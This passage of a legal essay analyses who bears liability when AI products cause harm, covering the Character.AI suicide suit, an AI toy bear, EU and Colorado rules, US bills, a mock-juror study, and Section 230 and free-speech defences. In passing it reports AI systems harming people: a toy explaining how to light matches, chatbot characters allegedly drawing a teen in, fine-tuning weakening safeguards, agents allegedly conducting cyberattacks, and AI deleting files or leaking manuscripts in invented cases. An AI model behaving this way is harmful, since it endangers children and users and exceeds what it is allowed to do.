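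Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, and in 2021 they wanted to release it to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some of its employees also raised concerns that people would read too much meaning into a model's words. The two men left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later.

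In May 2023 Google began supplying the new company with cloud computing in return for debt that could convert into shares. In August 2024 it licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders. Garcia alleged that the founders had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules, and that the deal left behind "a shell of a company". If the deal did leave a shell, her claim against Google mattered more, because the company might not be able to pay damages.

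In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss on 21 May 2025. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts the claimant alleges are true and decides whether they would support a claim.

Conway held that Google could be liable as the maker of a component because Garcia alleged that engineers had invented and first built the app's own model at Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. Character Technologies' use of technology similar to LaMDA would not have been enough on its own, because Google had made that technology public and anyone could have copied it. The alleged defect was the model's human manner, which led Sewell to treat the characters as real.

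On participation, Conway relied on Google's cloud service. Garcia alleged that the app couldn't have existed without Google's specialised chips. Conway contrasted this with an earlier Florida case, in which a company that designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn had not substantially participated in the car's design, since most parts have to be designed to fit a larger product.

The chip reasoning is the weakest part of the ruling. Renting out computers is different from integrating a model into an app, and the alleged defect was in how the characters talked, not in the hardware. If supplying chips were enough, a cloud company could be participating in the design of almost any AI product that runs on its machines. The allegation that Google's engineers built the model fits section 5 much better, but Garcia would have had to prove it.

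Conway also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted the company's wrong. Such a claim requires that the defendant actually knew of someone else's wrong and substantially helped them commit it. The celebrities who promoted FTX escaped similar claims because they had only missed warning signs. But Conway thought a jury could infer from Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA that Google knew the app was defective.

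Google argued that nobody can knowingly aid a strict product liability wrong, because that wrong doesn't depend on knowledge. Conway disagreed because a helper can know that a product is defective even if its maker would be liable without knowing. She also distinguished *Taamneh*, the case about ISIS and social media. Twitter had offered terrorists the same service as everyone else, whereas Google's service was available only to sophisticated customers and, according to Garcia, Google had tailored it to this customer.

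Conway also found that the defendants owed users like Sewell a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She dismissed only one claim, for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The founders had argued that a Florida court had no power over them, and Conway gave Garcia time to gather evidence on that.

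Google said it strongly disagreed. Its spokesperson called the two companies "entirely separate" and denied that Google had created, designed or managed the app or any component of it (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*, 2025).

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, criticised both rulings on Google. He read them as suggesting that any company that lets others build on its language model might be strictly liable for whatever they build. He argued that model makers would then keep their models to themselves, further concentrating an industry that a few companies already dominate. He added that he wasn't enough of an expert in product liability to know how far Conway was going beyond existing law.

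The ruling is narrower than he fears, though his worry is reasonable. Garcia still had to allege that the model was defective or that Google had taken a substantial part in the app's design, and few developers have the kind of history with a customer that Google has with Character Technologies. A toymaker's ordinary supplier could use the car seat example in its defense.

Goldman's argument about knowledge is stronger. Employees had raised their concerns by 2021, before the founders had a company or an app. Google or Character Technologies might have dealt with the problem since then, and Conway couldn't consider evidence of that at such an early stage of the case. Goldman expected that the facts about the cloud service might also look different later.

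On 7 January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case and similar ones from Colorado, Texas and New York. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. So no jury heard the evidence about Google, and no appeal court reviewed the ruling, which other judges may find persuasive but don't have to follow.

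### The bear and its supplier

The Kumma bear is closer to the owl. FoloToy built it on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI sold to developers generally. The bear gave its answers about matches to PIRG's testers, not to a child, so there was no injury to sue over. But suppose a child had been burned.

FoloToy would be in the toymaker's position. It sold the finished bear, so it couldn't escape strict liability by blaming OpenAI. A family in Ohio would have trouble suing a company in Singapore and collecting from it, so the family's lawyer would consider suing OpenAI as well.

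A claim against OpenAI would be difficult. GPT-4o wasn't defective as a general model merely because it could explain how to light a match, and selling access to it isn't substantial participation in designing FoloToy's bear. OpenAI could add that FoloToy had broken its policies, the reason it gave for cutting off the company's access.

The family's best argument would be negligence, which doesn't depend on section 5 in the same way. OpenAI could suspend FoloToy within days of PIRG's report, so it had some control over the risk, and control was part of Conway's reason for finding a duty of care in *Garcia*. OpenAI also didn't ask PIRG's testers what they meant to build, though asking whether a product was for children would have taken almost no effort. A jury might well think that a reasonable developer would ask, at least after the first reports about toys.

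The component rule doesn't encourage a developer to ask what its customer is making. A developer avoids substantial participation in the product's design by asking nothing, but moves towards it by asking, suggesting a stricter filter and reviewing the result. Courts could reduce this problem by holding that safety advice isn't participation in design, and that a supplier's deliberate ignorance counts against it in negligence. They haven't had to decide either point for AI models.

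### Changing someone else's product

A firm can also become liable by altering someone else's finished product. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer.

The directive uses product-safety law's definition of a substantial modification where there is one. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk. The person who made the change can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that the change didn't affect.

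The toymaker can be liable for the owl without this rule because it is already the manufacturer. The rule matters for firms that handle the product later, such as a chain of nursery schools that buys finished owls, alters them and sells them to parents.

The chain might start by changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. If the new prompt tells the owl to speak Spanish and talk about farm animals, the purpose stays the same and the danger probably does too. But both conditions are probably met if it tells the owl to act as a nurse and advise children who feel ill. Rewriting a few lines of text can therefore make the chain a manufacturer, even though the model itself is unchanged.

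*Fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on new examples, is harder to judge. The chain might train the owl's model on a few thousand of its own bedtime stories. This could raise the risk without the chain noticing, since Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safeguards even when the new examples were innocent. The outcome then depends on the other condition. If the toymaker offered fine-tuning as a service and considered it in its risk assessment, the chain may not have made a substantial modification. If the chain found a way to fine-tune the model without the toymaker's help, it probably has.

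The clearest case is removing the safety filter, perhaps because it slows the owl's replies. This changes the toy's performance and raises the risk, and few toymakers would plan for it. But the rule covers only changes outside the manufacturer's control, and the directive treats changes that the manufacturer authorises or consents to as within its control. If the toymaker gave the schools a switch to turn the filter off, it probably remains the only manufacturer and is liable for what happens after they use it.

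American law mostly uses the same idea as a defence for the original maker. Section 402A applies only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court considered a plastics machine with a safety gate. The buyer had cut a hole in the gate to make a product that the machine wasn't built for, and a worker's hand was caught in the machine. The court held that the maker wasn't liable for the design, however foreseeable the change was, because the buyer had destroyed a key safety feature. In a 1998 case about a meat grinder without its guard, the same court held that a maker may still have to warn people of the danger of removing a guard.

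| What the nursery chain does | EU directive | New York approach |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the owl to speak Spanish | Chain is not a manufacturer | Toymaker is still liable |
| Tells the owl to act as a nurse | Chain is probably a manufacturer | Toymaker has a fair defence |
| Fine-tunes the model on its own stories | Depends on the toymaker's risk assessment | Depends on whether the change was substantial |
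| Removes the filter itself | Chain is a manufacturer | Toymaker has a strong defence on design, but may have had to warn |
| Turns the filter off with the toymaker's switch | Toymaker is liable | Toymaker is probably liable, because it designed the switch |

No court has applied the rules in either column to a language model, so the table is only an interpretation of them.

The *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, would treat developers of the most advanced models as the manufacturers of those models unless a third party has substantially altered them. Much depends on what judges count as a substantial alteration. If ordinary fine-tuning qualified, a developer could avoid responsibility for most business uses of its model because its customers routinely adjust it.

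### Article 25 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a separate rule about modification, which concerns regulatory duties such as testing and documentation, not compensation. Those duties fall mainly on the *provider*, the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market, and are heaviest for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants.

Under Article 25, another firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it in a way that leaves it high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

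An employer that instructs a general chatbot to rank job applicants could become a provider in this way, even if the instruction is only one paragraph long. The threshold for fine-tuning is different. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of that model only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. A toymaker fine-tuning a model on a few thousand stories would use a tiny fraction of that. So the Act can place heavier duties on a firm that changes an instruction than on one that retrains the model.

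The two laws are connected because an injured person can more easily prove a defect under the directive if the firm broke a mandatory safety requirement. This connection will take time to matter, since EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay implementation of the AI Act, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes. The Commission had proposed delaying the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including toys. Whether the owl would be high-risk depends partly on whether toy-safety law requires an outside body to assess it.

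### Colorado's division of fault

If both the integrator and the developer are liable, the loss has to be divided, and Colorado has written a rule for one kind of case. In 2026 it replaced its broad 2024 AI law with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which covers automated technology that materially influences decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. The duties begin on 1 January 2027. The law covers a bank that builds a loan-scoring tool on someone else's model, but not a talking owl.

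Besides the company that trained the model, the statute's definition of "developer" covers a firm that makes a component meant for such a tool and a firm that deliberately modifies another technology so that it becomes one. The maker of the earlier version is not a developer if an unrelated firm changed the technology's intended use. Neither is a component maker that didn't actually know where its component ended up.

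Developers must tell the firms that use their tools about known limitations and material updates, and both must keep records for at least three years. Developers' records include version numbers and change logs. The burned girl's claim could fail in a dispute over which version of the model the owl was running on the day of the fire, and similar records would settle that dispute.

The attorney general enforces these duties, and the statute gives individuals no new right to sue. Its rule on fault applies to lawsuits under the state's existing anti-discrimination law. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains that each party is liable according to its relative fault, and that the developer is liable only if the customer used the tool for its intended purpose. The statute does not expand joint and several liability beyond existing law. It also voids contract terms that would make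 someone else pay for a party's own discriminatory use of AI.

Suppose a rejected borrower loses $100,000, and a jury puts 30% of the fault on the developer and the rest on the bank. The developer generally owes only $30,000, even if the bank is insolvent. If the bank used the tool for something other than its intended purpose, the developer owes nothing, even if it could easily have foreseen that use.

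Developers will therefore want to describe their intended uses narrowly. This is harder because the statute also covers how a firm markets and configures a tool, not just what its documents state. A salesman who promises a bank better lending decisions can undo a narrow description in the terms of service. The test of actual knowledge is less demanding, and it gives a component maker the same reason not to ask questions that section 5 gives the owl's developer.

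### Proposals in Congress

Congress has several proposals before it that would divide responsibility differently, and none is law.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 30 September 2025. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can sue the manufacturer (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025). The bill would let an injured person sue a developer over a bad design, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product, or under strict liability. A deployer would be liable for misusing a system or changing it without permission, but could ask to be dropped from the case if the developer was within the court's reach and able to pay, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

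That is close to the Texas rule for innocent sellers, with the developer in the manufacturer's place. It would suit a school that merely hands out someone else's chatbot. It suits the toymaker less well, because the toymaker wrote the owl's instructions and chose its filter. The developer's wealth would be an odd reason to excuse the toymaker. Much would depend on whether a court classed the toymaker as a deployer or as a developer of its own system.

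The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits, which would help a family with a claim against a company like FoloToy. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, it would apply to every suit filed after its enactment, even if the harm happened earlier. Applying the law to past harm can compensate people, but it can't make anyone more careful about products they have already released.

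Two proposals from October 2026 concern AI agents, which can do damage even when no customer has built a product with them. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over what their agents do, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A third party is someone who had no dealings with any of the firms, like the girl's visiting friend.

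Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks by its models and agents, claiming that the company had knowingly developed and tested these systems without adequate safeguards.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who would answer |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Whoever is otherwise liable, without the excuse that the AI acted autonomously |
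| Colorado SB 26-189 | Enacted; duties start January 2027 | Each party for its share; developer only for intended uses |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced September 2025 | Developer first; deployer for misuse or unauthorised changes |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Introduced | Operators and developers of agents, for hacking |
| CLAIM Act | Draft | Developers, to third parties |
| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Developers and deployers, under a duty of care |
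| Future of Life Institute model bill | Text for states to adopt | Developer, unless someone substantially altered the model; joint and several liability |

The duty of care in the Trump America AI Act would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). By contrast, under a federal policy framework summarised by The Fulcrum, developers shouldn't be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. The two positions could lead to opposite results for a model inside a toy if a court regarded the toymaker's careless use as misuse.

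### How jurors divide the blame

Juries usually set the percentages of fault, and jurors may want to blame the AI in part. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to that blame when the law doesn't let jurors assign fault to the AI. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and published their analysis plan in advance.

Each participant read two of four invented cases. In one, fraudsters used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In another, a man with kidney trouble followed a weight-loss plan that a friend had got from a chatbot. In the third, an AI system leaked a confidential manuscript, and in the fourth, an AI system deleted business files. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI. They then learned that an AI system isn't a legal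 person and can't bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the blame at least once. They blamed it most often in the cases about the manuscript and the deleted files, which the researchers had written so that the deploying company helped cause the harm.

In the manuscript case, three participants initially assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One later moved the AI's whole 15% to the company. Another divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares, giving the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, which lowered the company's share even though the AI no longer had any.

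Such differences can cost a victim a lot. If the award were $5 million and a court deducted the victim's share of fault, raising that share from 10% to 25% would reduce the victim's recovery by $750,000.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), the victim or the user took on some of the AI's share. This count assumes that all the AI's blame should go to the company, so it includes people who simply raised everyone's share in proportion. Measured against proportional scaling, blame shifted to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that people were shifting blame, although a victim loses money either way. Two of the four cases were written so that the company had done nothing to cause the harm, and in those it isn't obviously wrong to assign the AI's share to someone else.

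In the last stage, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether people change the percentages of fault they assign once they know how those percentages affect payments. Two-thirds of the participants learned about a rule with a sharp threshold, such as joint and several liability, or the rule that a victim who is half at fault gets nothing. A calculator showed them the resulting payments. Only 10 of their 258 answers moved across the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among people who hadn't learned of such a rule. The pooled estimate of the shift in the victim's favour was 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6. One person cut a victim's share of fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the award, and gave the same reasons as before.

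Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for firms and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. A victim could then collect from the company the share of damages that had shifted to a user who can't pay. They argue that jurors seem unlikely to blame an innocent company just so the victim gets paid. Colorado has chosen the opposite rule for discrimination cases. The proposed rule wouldn't help when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

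The participants worked alone from a few paragraphs, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and then argue with one another. The study also treats the developer and the deployer as one company, on the grounds that two firms can settle the matter by contract. That works if both firms are solvent. But if the toymaker is bankrupt, the girl's award may depend on the percentage of responsibility a jury assigns to the developer, and the experiment didn't ask anyone to choose between the two firms.

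## Section 230, free speech and federal override as defences

A claim against an intermediary can meet every test described so far and still fail. Section 230 protects online services from liability for what other people publish through them. The First Amendment limits what a court may award damages for, as well as what a legislature may ban. Federal law can also override state law, and almost every claim the burned girl's family could bring is a state claim.

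### How Section 230 works

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, the year after the Prodigy ruling, partly so that services could screen their users' posts without becoming liable for the ones they missed. Courts usually ask three questions, which the Ninth Circuit set out in *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009):

1. Is the defendant a provider or user of an *interactive computer service*? The definition covers almost anything that gives several people access to a server, so it includes websites and app stores, and probably a toy that sends its conversations to one.
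2. Does the claim treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information? It does if the defendant could have met the alleged duty only by checking, editing or removing content.
3. Did another *information content provider* supply that information?

If the answer to all three is yes, the defendant wins, often before trial, even if it knew about the problem. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone posted advertisements for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Angry strangers kept calling Zeran, and he complained to AOL repeatedly, but he lost his case. But Section 230 doesn't protect anyone from federal criminal charges, intellectual property claims or certain claims about sex trafficking.

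Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. Two firms can therefore both be providers of the same sentence, and the statute protects neither of them for it. Every website helps its users to publish, so courts had to decide how much help makes a website a provider too. Under their usual test, *material contribution*, a service is a provider if it contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

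In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to filter listings. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory answers, though it was protected for whatever users typed into an open comments box. The court said that an editor who corrects the spelling in a user's post stays protected, but would lose that protection by deleting the "not" from "he did not steal the artwork".

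### Who in the owl's story could use it

| Defendant and claim | Does Section 230 protect them? | How settled |
|---|---|---|
| Video maker, for what she says in her video | No | Settled |
| Video maker, for sharing the toymaker's clip without comment | Probably | Fairly settled, but not for paid sharing |
| Social media platform, for carrying her advertisement | Usually | Disputed if the platform's tools shaped the advertisement |
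| Marketplace, for a stuffed owl it delivered | No | Fairly settled |
| App store, for listing the owl as an app | Probably, for the listing itself | Untested for chatbot apps |
| Developer, for what its model writes | Probably not | Untested on appeal |
| Toymaker, for passing on the model's answer | Probably not | Untested |

The video maker is the provider of her own words, even if the toymaker wrote the script. But Section 230 protects users as well as services. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that a woman who had reposted someone else's article to internet newsgroups wasn't liable for defamation in it. The video maker could make the same argument if she shared the toymaker's clip without comment, but she would be the provider of any words she added, such as "totally safe, we love it".

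A firm can also lose Section 230 protection by organising other people's promotion. LeadClick ran a network of marketers who advertised weight-loss products on fake news sites, with invented reporters and customer comments. LeadClick hadn't created the sites, but it recruited and paid the marketers, told some of them what to change, and bought advertising space on real news sites to attract readers. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that LeadClick had helped develop the deceptive content, and upheld an $11.9 million judgment for the FTC.

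Section 230 usually protects a platform that merely carries an advertisement, even if the platform earns money from it. In *Goddard v. Google* (2009), a federal judge in California dismissed a customer's case over advertisements for fraudulent mobile phone subscriptions. Two rulings from 2024 allowed some claims over scam advertisements to proceed. In *Calise v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit held that two people cheated by Facebook advertisers couldn't sue Meta for negligence, but could sue it for breaking its promise to act against scams. In *Forrest v. Meta*, an Australian mining magnate sued over fake crypto advertisements that used his face. The judge refused to dismiss the case because Meta's advertising tools might have shaped the advertisements.

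The second ruling matters more for AI, because platforms now offer to write advertisements for their customers. Suppose the toymaker uploads a photograph of the owl, and the platform's software adds the line "tested safe for four-year-olds". If nobody tested the owl, the platform supplied the false claim, which looks like a material contribution.

Section 230 hardly affects sales of physical goods. When Amazon raised it as a defence in *Bolger*, the California case about the exploding battery, the court held that Bolger's claim rested on Amazon's role in selling and delivering the battery, not on what the merchant wrote in the listing. A federal appeals court had reached much the same conclusion in 2019 in a case about a headlamp.

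An app is a harder case because delivering it and publishing it are almost the same act. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), people lost cryptocurrency to a fake wallet app from Apple's store. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred their claims that Apple should have screened or removed the app. But in 2022, a federal judge let players of casino-style games sue Apple for processing their payments, though not for hosting the games. So if the owl were an app, the store would probably be protected from a claim that it shouldn't have listed the app, but less protected if it took a share of each month's subscription. A store that promised parents it had checked every children's app would be responsible for that promise.

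### When the content comes from a model

Section 230 covers information provided by someone else, so it fits a chatbot's answers poorly. No third party wrote the owl's sentence about matches. The developer trained the model that composed it, and so seems responsible at least "in part" for creating it. At the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond picking or arranging other people's content. The Court decided the case without addressing the question.

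The developer's first reply is that the model only recombines what other people wrote. Courts protect some automated recombination. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's search page ran together fragments of a legal text so that a man seemed to have been involved in a case of indecency with a child. He sued and lost because every word came from someone else's page. An answer that quotes a website could get the same protection, but the owl's answer doesn't quote anyone.

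The other reply is that the user asked for the output. That is more plausible when a user dictates a defamatory story and asks the chatbot to tidy it up. The girl asked about birthday candles, and the model added the part that hurt her.

The toymaker didn't train the model, so it can argue that another provider, the developer, supplied the answer and the owl merely passed it on. If a court agreed, Section 230 would protect the toymaker because the answer came from the developer, and would leave the developer unprotected for the same reason. The argument is weak here because the toymaker wrote the owl's instructions and chose its filter, and so helped to shape what the owl told children. It would be stronger for a firm that embeds an unmodified chatbot in its website. But that firm would still have to show that the claim concerned publishing, which a claim about an unsafe toy may not.

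No American appeals court appears to have decided these questions, and the companies have made little use of Section 230. Character Technologies, for example, didn't rely on it when it asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case.

German courts have been more willing to treat AI-generated text as the company's own. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating a false claim about the funding of Campact, a campaign group, and in 2026 a German court ruled that Google is responsible for its AI summaries. EU law protects online hosts from liability for information that users provide, but a summary written by Google's model doesn't obviously qualify. The protection is also narrower than Section 230 because a host loses it by failing to act quickly after learning of unlawful content.

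Congress has considered settling the question by statute. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove Section 230's protection when the claim involves a service's use or provision of generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it without a vote that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to repeal Section 230 altogether after two years, which has not become law. The 2023 bill might change little for developers, who probably lack protection already. It would have a larger effect on platforms that use generative AI to rewrite other people's advertisements and posts, because they could no longer defend themselves by disputing how much they had contributed to the content.

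### Claims about design

A claimant can also avoid Section 230 by suing over how a service works instead of the content its users post. The leading case is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car, which had reached 123 miles an hour, left the road. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed on a photograph or video. Their parents alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for reaching 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't apply because Snap had made the filter, the parents were suing it as a designer, and it could have met its duty without removing any user's messages.

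The family could bring design claims of this kind over the owl, arguing that its filter weakened over long conversations or that parents couldn't switch off certain subjects. But a claimant can't avoid Section 230 just by calling a failure to delete posts a design defect, so courts have to ask what the company would have had to do differently.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) goes further. TikTok's recommendation page showed ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of a "challenge" to choke oneself until passing out, and she died trying it. Another user had made the video, but the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court ruling from the same summer that platforms express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts. The judges reasoned that if choosing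 posts is a platform's own expression under the First Amendment, the platform can't also treat it as someone else's speech under Section 230.

The Fourth Circuit disagreed in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), where the daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 attack on a Charleston church blamed Facebook's algorithm for the killer's radicalisation. The court held that arranging content is part of publishing it. So if an app store's software recommended the owl app to a six-year-old, the store might be liable for the recommendation in Philadelphia but not in Charleston.

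### The social media trials of 2026

In 2026, juries heard the design argument in cases brought by people and governments who say social media platforms are addictive by design and harmed children. Most of the companies sued built the platforms themselves, so the results are more directly relevant to AI developers and integrators than to shops or promoters.

On 24 March a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. Fortune (2026) reported that jurors found Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. They found thousands of violations, for a total penalty of $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal. The claims about misleading statements concerned Meta's own words, so Section 230 has little bearing on them. According to a Claims Journal headline that summer, a further order against Meta in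 the state, for a teenage mental health fund, was for $567 million.

The next day a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, named in court as KGM, and awarded her $3 million in compensation, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The jury added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, as Mealey's reported in *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

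During the trial, the companies' lawyers repeatedly objected that the evidence strayed into content posted by others. KGM's lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. The two are hard to separate, because autoplay can harm people only if the videos are interesting enough to keep them watching. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. The appeal should give a California appeals court the chance to decide how far *Lemmon*'s reasoning extends to features that show people more of what others have posted.

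On 10 April the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's suit over Instagram proceed. According to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026), the court reasoned that the alleged harm came from the platform's design, not from the information it published.

The Ninth Circuit could have ruled on the same question for about 2,400 federal lawsuits, a figure from Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims* (2026). On 10 August it decided only that the companies had appealed too early. The trial judge had held that Section 230 blocked some claims and not others. Meta wanted to appeal the ruling on the claims that were not blocked immediately, but the Ninth Circuit held that it must wait for a final judgment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a campaign group that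 backed the plaintiffs. Its *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) notes that the Tenth Circuit, the only other federal appeals court to have considered the point, agrees, and that Meta has asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

This procedural ruling could matter a lot to smaller intermediaries. Before a final judgment, a defendant has to hand over internal documents and perhaps sit through a trial, and Section 230 is much less useful to a company that can't afford to get that far. Apple can wait three years for its app store's appeal, but a small website that resells other people's chatbots would probably settle.

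Many of the 2026 cases ended in settlements. In May, four companies settled the first federal test case brought by a school district, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against big technology companies. The next such case, from Tucson, is due in January 2027. Tennessee's trial against Meta began in July and, according to CVN's *State of Tennessee v. META Platforms Inc., et al* (2026), ended in a settlement on 26 August.

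On the same day, Meta agreed to settle with more than 40 state attorneys general. It would pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, depending on whether TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube and others later accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). Meta would also have to make changes including default daily time limits for children, a block on overnight use that only a parent can lift, and an independent auditor, according to the California Attorney General's Office. A court still had to approve the deal. The settlement does not end the suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

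Settlements set no precedent, so Section 230's reach over design claims is less certain than the settlement amounts might lead readers to think. Still, an AI company has a weaker defence than Meta did, because Meta could argue that other people made the videos.

### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

A company sued over a chatbot's words may do better with the First Amendment than with Section 230. Arguing both is awkward, because Section 230 helps a company that says the words came from someone else, while a free speech defence is easiest for a company that says they are its own.

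In *Garcia*, the Florida case about Sewell Setzer's death, the defendants got around this by relying on the rights of listeners. The First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as the right to express it, so users of Character.AI would have a right to its characters' words whoever the speaker is. Goldman thought this was clever in one respect, because the company never had to say that it published the words and so could still deny publishing them in, say, a defamation case.

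Judge Conway accepted that the defendants could assert their users' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the model's output is speech "at this stage". She found that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, or why the cases protecting video games applied. So she refused to dismiss the claims on this ground. She left open whether chatbot output can be speech and whether the claims would fail if it were. The case settled in January 2026 before she could return to either question.

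Goldman called the ruling on speech clearly wrong, since stringing words together is what speech is. He thought a court could question who was speaking, but not whether there was speech. He also pointed to *Angelilli v. Activision*, where a federal court in Illinois rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, partly because expression doesn't lose its protection because it is engaging. He argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them. That argument became weaker a month later, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

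Three digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), have since made a fuller case for protection in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF, 2026). They argue that a model's answers result from many human choices about its training data, the answers its trainers reward and its instructions. *Moody* protects choices like these when platforms make them about other people's posts. Courts have also protected computer code, search results and video games whose content depends on what the player does. The groups see no reason to treat a model differently because it is sold as a product, since books and films are products too.

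The best reply comes from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, which Conway cited. Barrett wondered whether a platform's owners are still expressing themselves if they tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to decide which posts those are. Nobody at the toymaker chose the sentence about matches or would have approved it. Barrett's opinion binds no court and leaves the question open. But if a toymaker answers it by pointing to its careful instructions and its choice of filter, it also proves that it helped create the output, which it must deny to use Section 230.

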